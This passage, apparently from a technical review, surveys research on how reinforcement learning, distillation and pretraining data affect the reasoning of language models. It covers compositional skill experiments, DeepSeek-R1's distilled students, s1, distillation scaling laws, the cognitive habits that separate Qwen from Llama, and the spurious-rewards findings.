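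Qu tested this on problems with two to four operations, using three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. Qu made six versions of each model, each with different supervised training, and then applied the same GRPO procedure to every version. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on 150 new problems before and after GRPO. The post-GRPO figures are averages over three runs.

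| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

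In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G separately with almost perfect accuracy, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning, so mastering every component was not enough. A hundred combined examples changed the outcome for both Qwen models.

Gemma is the exception, and Qu attributes its improvement to rare successes on the training problems. Before GRPO, Gemma solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for the improvement to start. Qu found this by examining the logs afterwards and gives no matching count for the Qwen models, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

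GRPO improved all nine of the 18 combinations of model and history that had solved at least one test problem beforehand, but only one of the nine that had solved none. Primitive coverage predicted improvement less well. In the third row, the models had seen G only inside combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to apply G by itself but used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved these models. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions.

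This is one researcher's study of small models on two trivial operations, but it suggests how the earlier results could both be right. Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes combined functions correctly before reinforcement learning, while the model in *Select and Improve* may never have completed a chain.

### Rewarding partial solutions

If a model never produces a complete solution, it can sometimes learn from partial credit instead. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none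 of that family's 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary GRPO, rewarding only programs that passed every test, and the model did not improve. They then rewarded it for the fraction of tests each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but almost no programs passed every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%, and the final model could solve the whole family of puzzles.

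A model can still learn when its success rate looks like zero on a graph. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 450 steps would yield about 350 correct programs. The partial reward moved the model to a point where it occasionally produced complete solutions, though it probably did not teach the solution itself. Replaying earlier successes made the success rate jump sooner.

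The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model learned to pass some of the tests but never all. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial reward, but only if the easier puzzles resembled the target ones. Training on puzzles about matching patterns led to near-complete success, while training on puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not. The result shows that a model can learn to solve problems it had never solved in a large sample of attempts. Sun and colleagues did not measure the component skills separately, so it is unclear whether the model combined old skills or acquired new ones.

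### Problems just beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training, whereas the experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma began with models whose pretraining data the researchers did not control. Their program generates a graph of quantities, each computed from earlier ones by simple arithmetic, then turns it into a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can appear in different settings. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate step matched the graph, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

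In one study, researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems of these lengths, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model with GRPO on problems of different lengths.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every copy improved when given one attempt, but none improved when given 128 (pass@128). On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%, even for lengths the model had not practised. Training on problems too easy or too hard did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues call the useful problems the model's "edge of competence", meaning that it usually fails them but succeeds within many attempts. They recommend retesting during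 training, since problems that were too hard may become suitable as the model improves.

They argue that this reconciles the two sides of the large-k debate, because studies that found no expansion used problems that pretraining had already covered, but this explains only part of the disagreement. It fits the results on their short problems, because their base model solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, which left pass@128 little room to rise. Yue and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics did leave room for improvement, yet reinforcement learning made few new problems solvable. The explanation holds there only if the unsolved problems were too hard or the training problems too easy.

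The number of operations is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented Countdown solutions as trees. During reinforcement learning, models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, unbalanced ones. Even among expressions of the same depth, they continued to struggle when the nested part was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). A model may therefore be ready to learn one kind of four-number expression but not another.

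In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining data and kept the reinforcement learning fixed. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, whose share they varied. Reinforcement learning used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to learn it. At 1%, they learned to solve its problems even with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60%. The outcome of reinforcement learning therefore depended on a small difference in the pretraining data that could easily go unnoticed in the average loss.

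Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T = (5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each (6), and L the length in tokens (2,048). One problem in reinforcement learning therefore cost as much as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems of the length they practised, the models did best with one attempt when reinforcement learning took 20% of the budget. On the longest problems, a share of 80% worked better. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on those problems. So a modest amount of next-token training on the right problems made the later reinforcement learning more productive.

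### From toy tasks to mathematics and code

A problem like func_2(func_16(x)) specifies which skills to combine, so the model only has to apply them, whereas in real mathematics a solver must usually work out the combination too. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* separates planning from execution on the MATH benchmark, where GRPO mainly improved execution. The study used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each solution contained all the essential steps, and then whether the model had carried them out correctly. GRPO reduced elementary arithmetic and logical errors, but not errors in high-school mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, GRPO made two problems newly solvable in a sample of the training set, and none in the test set.

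*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* also describes a toy task in which a small transformer had to infer a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then apply them. GRPO again mostly made execution more reliable. The range of problems the model could solve grew more when the researchers removed misleading cues from the pretraining data, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as many problems in reinforcement learning. Poor planning can therefore improve, at least when there are few actions to choose from.

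*Composition-RL* (2026) joins real mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The researchers trained models on pairs and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on pairs helps with longer chains therefore holds for much larger models and more realistic problems, although the joined problems still state how their parts connect.

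Results are less encouraging when the model must find the connection between skills itself. For *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time, and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, and their own model also failed when it practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise recommends training on combined tasks, which also improved the individual skills.

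Skills can be easier to combine in programming than in mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate training problems for features such as gravity, moving containers and multiple objects. On some combinations it had never practised, such as a moving container with gravity, the model's success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that a programmer can often combine features by joining pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning. The model's success rate stayed near zero on simulations that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

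The toy results therefore carry over best to tasks whose parts are clear and fit together in an obvious way, as in much ordinary programming. They are weaker evidence about mathematics, where problems rarely come with a list of the skills they require and may have several valid solutions. Qu suggests also measuring how hard it is to combine skills in mathematics, by giving the model the first few steps of a known solution and seeing how much more often it finishes correctly. A large improvement would suggest that the model has the later skills but cannot reach the point where it needs them. Qu has so far tested the framework only on the digit task.

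## Distillation: abilities taken from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions the model writes itself, so a model that never completes a task learns little from it. Distillation avoids this limit because a stronger model, the teacher, supplies solutions that the student cannot yet produce. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. It reached 72.6% by imitating a teacher instead, and most of what produced that higher score happened in the teacher's training.

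### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written solutions. The teacher answers a set of problems, a program or another model usually discards the wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest. This requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose weights are secret.

A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position the teacher gives a probability p(a) to every token a in the vocabulary, and the student's loss is

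−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where q(a) is the student's own probability for the token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives 0.6 to "factor", 0.3 to "square" and 0.1 to everything else. A written solution shows the student only one of these choices. The probabilities also show that "square" was a reasonable alternative and that most other words were not. If the teacher wrote the solution over and over, the student would eventually see the same proportions, so matching probabilities mainly removes the noise of seeing one sample at a time. In its plain form, this method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share.

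Both methods train the student on text it did not write. When the student later writes on its own, an early mistake can leave it continuing from text unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues described the method in a 2023 paper subtitled "Learning from self-generated mistakes".

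A common score for each token is log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is −0.22. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9. The largest penalties therefore fall on tokens that the teacher was much less likely to write than the student.

### Signal per token

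With verifiable rewards, a whole attempt earns a single 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The mathematics solutions in DeepSeek's distillation data averaged 6,094 tokens. Over an attempt of that length, even a full bit comes to only 0.00016 bits per token.

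A teacher's solution of the same length gives the student 6,094 targets, one per token. If the student's average loss were 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per token, the solution would contain about 4,400 bits that the student had not predicted. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities gives it a target for every vocabulary entry at every position, and on-policy distillation gives similarly dense feedback on the student's own text. These figures exaggerate distillation's advantage over a verifiable reward, because many of the teacher's bits concern wording, while the reward's single bit concerns whether the answer is right.

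The methods differ even more on solutions that the student almost never writes. Suppose the student gives probability q to a correct answer that is one token long. Training changes the token's logit, the raw score that the student converts into a probability. In basic reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward, the average update to the logit is proportional to q(1 − q), because the student must write the answer before it can earn the reward. In supervised fine-tuning on that answer, the update is proportional to 1 − q. At q = 0.001, the fine-tuning update is a thousand times larger than the average reinforcement learning update.

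On-policy distillation partly shares this weakness of reinforcement learning, because the teacher can score only the positions that the student reaches. The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide in the middle of a confused attempt that the teacher would never have written. Several papers examine when the method works and when it fails, including *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and, for mathematical reasoning, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

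### DeepSeek-R1's students

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a large experiment with reasoning traces. The DeepSeek team collected about 805,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. Roughly half were mathematics and a quarter programming, and most of the rest were general tasks such as writing and factual questions. An intermediate version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning, wrote the reasoning examples. The team sampled several responses to each problem, kept only correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

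They then fine-tuned six smaller models on the examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same data as a step towards the final R1, so it is in effect a seventh student. The last row of the table shows the intermediate version of R1 that wrote the reasoning in the examples.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
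|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Teacher | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |

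The 32B student came within two points of its teacher on AIME but was more than six behind on science and programming. The 1.5B student was especially uneven, scoring 20 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The largest student scored slightly higher than the teacher on three of the four benchmarks. This may be because the teacher's incorrect solutions were filtered out of the student's training data, but the two models also differed in their other training data.

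For comparison, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The model made 512 attempts per step, or more than five million in total. The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by 3 points on MATH-500, 7 on GPQA Diamond, 17 on LiveCodeBench and 26 on AIME. When each model's AIME answer was the most common one from 64 attempts, the distilled model still led, with 83.3% to 60.0%.

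The comparison used only one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better one might have narrowed the difference. It also left out the resources that went into the teacher. Still, it shows that a model's score after one kind of post-training can be far below what it could reach with another.

### Problems the student could not solve before

Yue and colleagues tested whether distillation adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, as reinforcement learning mostly does on short mathematics problems. They gave three models many attempts at each problem: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the R1 student built on it, and Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO model, which came from the same base. The distilled model's pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, stayed well above the base model's even at large k. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can introduce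 new patterns of reasoning and enlarge the set of problems a model can solve.

The result fits the arithmetic above, since training on a teacher's solution can make an unlikely answer more likely even if the student has never found it. But Yue and colleagues tested only one distilled model, and the two kinds of training differed greatly in scale. The distilled model learned from about 800,000 examples on many subjects, while the Dr. GRPO model trained for 27 hours on MATH problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distillation can expand the set of problems a model solves, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning on the same scale could not.

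### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 examples were enough for distillation to produce a large gain, far fewer than one would expect if distillation taught new reasoning. They began with 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics competitions and examinations, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and answer for each. After removing faulty examples, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose examples across 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces.

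They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At test time, they could make the model reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait", a method they call budget forcing.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
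| With budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. The choice of examples mattered more than their number, since 1,000 chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave much worse results. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the solutions in the chosen set as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they aimed to teach the process of reasoning.

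A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. More likely, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already had the necessary knowledge and techniques, and the examples taught it to work at length, check its steps and try another approach. *LIMO* ("Less is More for Reasoning", 2025) belongs to the same line of work. The explanation also fits Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that much of older models' weakness on MMLU came from unfamiliarity with the format.

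These results call for caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the three scores in the table represent 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. The starting model was also a chat model that had already had a good deal of post-training, and a weaker model might have needed many more examples. Distillation can also achieve more than it did with these 1,000 examples. The R1 student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, more than 20 points higher than *s1* without budget forcing, although it also had a stronger teacher.

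Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison with other models suggests that the choice of teacher can matter a lot. Two other 32B models each learned from 17,000 examples. Bespoke-32B, whose teacher was R1, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while Sky-T1, whose teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 43.3%. The teachers themselves scored 79.8% and 50.0%. The two projects probably differed in other ways too, so s1.1, a later version of *s1*, offers a closer comparison. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how s1.1 replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1.1 was better than the original.

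It is less clear how far distilled reasoning extends beyond the subjects in the training data. The 1,000 examples raised the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions by 8 points, compared with 23 on AIME. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's examples were labelled as science, yet its larger students did well on GPQA Diamond. But both datasets included some science, so these gains do not show transfer to an unfamiliar domain. If distillation mostly taught students how to work through problems, we would also expect a smaller gain on science, because many science questions depend on whether the student knows particular facts.

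### Limits set by the student

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared teachers that wrote long reasoning with teachers that wrote short reasoning, and large teachers with small ones, using ten students of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) summarises the finding that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning and did better when trained on shorter solutions.

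DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 28.9% on AIME, but it started from a model specialised in mathematics and trained on far more data than most students get. DeepSeek also did not train the same model on shorter solutions, which might have worked better still, so the result is not a clear counterexample.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the student's limits more exactly, though for pretraining and not for reasoning. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their law for the student's loss is

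L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where

- L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text after distillation;
- L_T is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text;
- N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S the number of tokens in its distillation;
- L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary pretraining on D_S tokens.

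The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Everything after the first L_T measures how far the student falls short of copying its teacher. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains longer. The factor in square brackets depends on whether the student or the teacher is the stronger learner.

With a strong teacher, the factor in square brackets is close to 1, and the law reduces to L_T + K · L_T^(−c₀), where K depends only on the student. Improving the teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. With invented values of c₀ = 6 and K = 42, a teacher with a loss of 2.4 gives a student loss of 2.62, a teacher at 2.2 gives 2.57, and a teacher at 2.0 gives 2.66. Busbridge and colleagues observed this reversal, known as the capacity gap, in their experiments. As the teacher improved, its probabilities became harder for the student to match, and the student eventually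 did worse.

The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit. It is still an approximation, because with positive constants the formula always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher, but in some runs the student did better than a weak teacher. The law also does not predict scores on mathematics or programming, so it supports a capacity gap in reasoning only by analogy.

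### The missing cost of the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Loss therefore remains an excellent predictor in distillation pretraining, but the forecaster needs the teacher's loss as well as the student's size and data.

For reasoning, the pretraining losses of the student and teacher are not enough to predict what the student gains from distillation, because the gain depends on the teacher's post-training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%, so training on their solutions would probably produce very different students.

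Compute is incomplete in the same way. Busbridge and colleagues estimate the cost of distillation as

C ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)(δ₁D_S + 3δ₂D_T)

where F(N) is the number of operations a model with N parameters needs to process one token, N_T is the teacher's number of parameters and D_T the number of tokens in its pretraining. The first term is the cost of training the student. The second is the cost of the teacher, which must compute its probabilities for the student's data and may also need pretraining. Setting δ₁ or δ₂ to zero leaves one of these costs out, as when the teacher already exists.

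The omitted compute can be large. If a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 20 billion tokens, and its 7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 140 billion, training the student takes about 2% of the total compute, with F(N) at roughly 2N. Busbridge and colleagues found that when they counted the compute used to train the teacher, distilling a single student always gave a worse result than using the same total for ordinary pretraining. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training.

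The imbalance is even greater for models distilled from R1. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek's examples took about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Pretraining the teacher's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴, over a thousand times as many. DeepSeek then used 147,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, create the training data and train R1. None of this appears in the 32B model's loss or training compute, so a forecast based on them would miss most of what produced its score.

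This dependence also limits how much distillation can improve the most capable models, because their developers have no stronger model to copy. The DeepSeek team call distillation economical and effective, but say that progress beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI trained the reasoning model described in *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) without distillation from other companies' models, and tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data. Its stated principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that imitated intelligence lacks the steerability and robustness a model needs to keep improving through long reinforcement learning.

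The model's score of 97.0% on AIME 2025 shows that a developer can reach a high level without an outside teacher, but not that a distilled model would have stopped improving sooner. Testing that would require running the same reinforcement learning on two copies of a base model, only one of which had first learned from a teacher. The ProRL runs are some evidence that distillation does not generally prevent further improvement, because they started from a model trained on R1's solutions and still raised its accuracy on single attempts.

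Microsoft AI did use self-distillation, in which the teacher is one of the developer's own models. This still transfers ability from one model to another, but the same developer trains both, so a forecaster who knew the developer's total compute could account for the teacher's compute.

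## Why two base models respond differently to the same training

The same reinforcement learning can improve one base model much more than another of the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. Each model had 250 steps of PPO with the same settings and four attempts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama finished at about 30%.

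In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when they trained the same two models with GRPO on MATH problems. Qwen improved substantially on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It usually gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

The models' starting scores on Countdown did not predict this difference. Pretraining loss would not have helped much either, because the two models have different corpora and tokenizers, so their losses are not comparable. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in how the base models reason and in their pretraining data.

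### Four habits of reasoning

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking intermediate results (verification), abandoning an approach that fails (backtracking), splitting a problem into steps (subgoal setting), and working back from the target (backward chaining). For example, a model using backward chaining to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 might start from 32 = 8 × 4 and then try to make 8 from the other three numbers (30 − 25 + 3).

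GPT-4o-mini was used to count the four habits. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four more often than either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-70B. Backtracking was still rare in the 70B model, so a much larger model did not necessarily have the habit. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common. Later it stopped writing out its checks and tried one solution after another, so counting phrases can miss some of the checking.

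Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the habits caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, write Countdown solutions that showed selected habits, then briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen.

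Two control groups showed that neither a round of fine-tuning nor longer answers were enough without the habits. Some copies of Llama trained on solutions with empty reasoning, and others on solutions filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as Claude's. After reinforcement learning, these copies scored about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as the original Llama.

Llama also did just as well when all of Claude's solutions were wrong but showed the right habits, so it didn't need to copy correct answers from the stronger model. This resembles the result of *s1*, where nearly half of the worked solutions were wrong.

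The experiment gives good causal evidence that the habits matter on Countdown, but the game suits them unusually well because a player can check any proposed solution with simple arithmetic and try another if it fails. Even on Countdown, after Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common but subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to differ between tasks such as programming and creative writing.

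### Changing the data before reinforcement learning

Claude's solutions were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues next tried to teach the habits with more general text. They selected one set of documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, that showed the habits and another that showed almost none. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each on 8.3 million tokens from a different set, before reinforcement learning on Countdown. The copy trained on text showing the habits matched Qwen2.5-3B, while the other improved little. The difference did not come merely from learning Qwen's style, because a Qwen model had rewritten both sets.

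A modern pretraining run uses trillions of tokens, so the effect of 8.3 million more would probably be hard to detect in the average loss on general web text. Yet those tokens roughly doubled Llama's final score.

In larger experiments on mathematics, Wang and colleagues mid-trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each on 20 billion tokens of different data, and then applied the same GRPO to every copy. Two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, improved the base model by similar amounts, with MegaMath-Web-Pro slightly better. The difference was much larger after GRPO. The model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro gained significantly, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus gained little and again repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

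Adding long worked solutions to the mid-training data further improved GRPO's results, but it also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in response length. A small amount of instruction-following data helped accuracy but did not prevent the instability. A different prompt template made response lengths grow more smoothly. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, worked best.

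Benchmark scores before GRPO missed some of these differences. In a longer mid-training run, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same as base models, but the later one did better after GRPO. (The learning rate fell throughout the run, so the two checkpoints differed in more than the amount of data.)

For their final models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then trained three versions on another 20 billion tokens each. The added data included long solutions for one version, short solutions for another, and a mixture for the third. Before GRPO, the 3B versions averaged 23.5% (long), 25.5% (short) and 27.3% (mixture) on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 10.6% for the original Llama. After GRPO, the version trained on long solutions performed best of the three and matched Qwen2.5-3B, although it started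 with the lowest average. At 1 billion parameters, the long-solution version remained slightly behind Qwen.

This shows that Llama's size and architecture did not prevent it from matching Qwen. We still don't know what in Qwen's pretraining made the difference, because Alibaba has not published the data. About 30% of the final 20 billion tokens for the long-solution version came from collections of reasoning written largely by DeepSeek models, so some of the improvement was distillation.

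### Random and wrong rewards

If the base model matters so much, a gain after reinforcement learning may depend little on the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards that carried less and less information about the right answer. The table shows the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
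| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers instead of random ones accounted for only 7.7 points of the largest gain. But random and wrong rewards almost never improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

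Random rewards can change a model's behavior even though they should push it in one direction as often as the other. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to the clipping in GRPO. If clipping sets in at a change of 20%, a token with an old probability of 0.05 has an upper limit of 0.06. Above that limit, good rewards stop raising the probability, but bad rewards still lower it. A token with an old probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so this one-sided downward push never applies to it. Below its lower limit of 0.72, bad rewards stop lowering the probability, but good rewards still raise it. Clipping therefore tends to protect tokens that are already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is.

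Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tends to write Python code to work out an answer, even though it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with random or wrong rewards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without.

By these figures, more frequent use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. At least 9.9 of the 21.4 points from random rewards must have another source, such as more accurate code or better use of the prompt. Shao and colleagues used the prompt recommended by Qwen's developers. Liu and colleagues had found that this model does much better with the question alone, so training may have recovered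 some accuracy lost to the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related objection that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from giving the model a few examples without further training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. If so, random rewards could raise its scores by making it produce remembered answers more often. Shao and colleagues' own results give this some support. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, both contests are small, so a difference of ten points is only three problems.

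*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network and attributes their retrieval to particular layers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. This assumes much of what the study needs to show, because a model that had learned to reason better would produce the same pattern.

Contamination of mathematics benchmarks also cannot explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual, but not on the others. Llama almost never wrote code on these tasks, so the effect does not depend on writing code either. The paper's explanation is that the effect depends on how well a model already suits the task.

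Shao and colleagues now say that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They recommend testing new methods on several model families, because researchers had tested many published methods mainly on Qwen.

### Known pretraining mixtures

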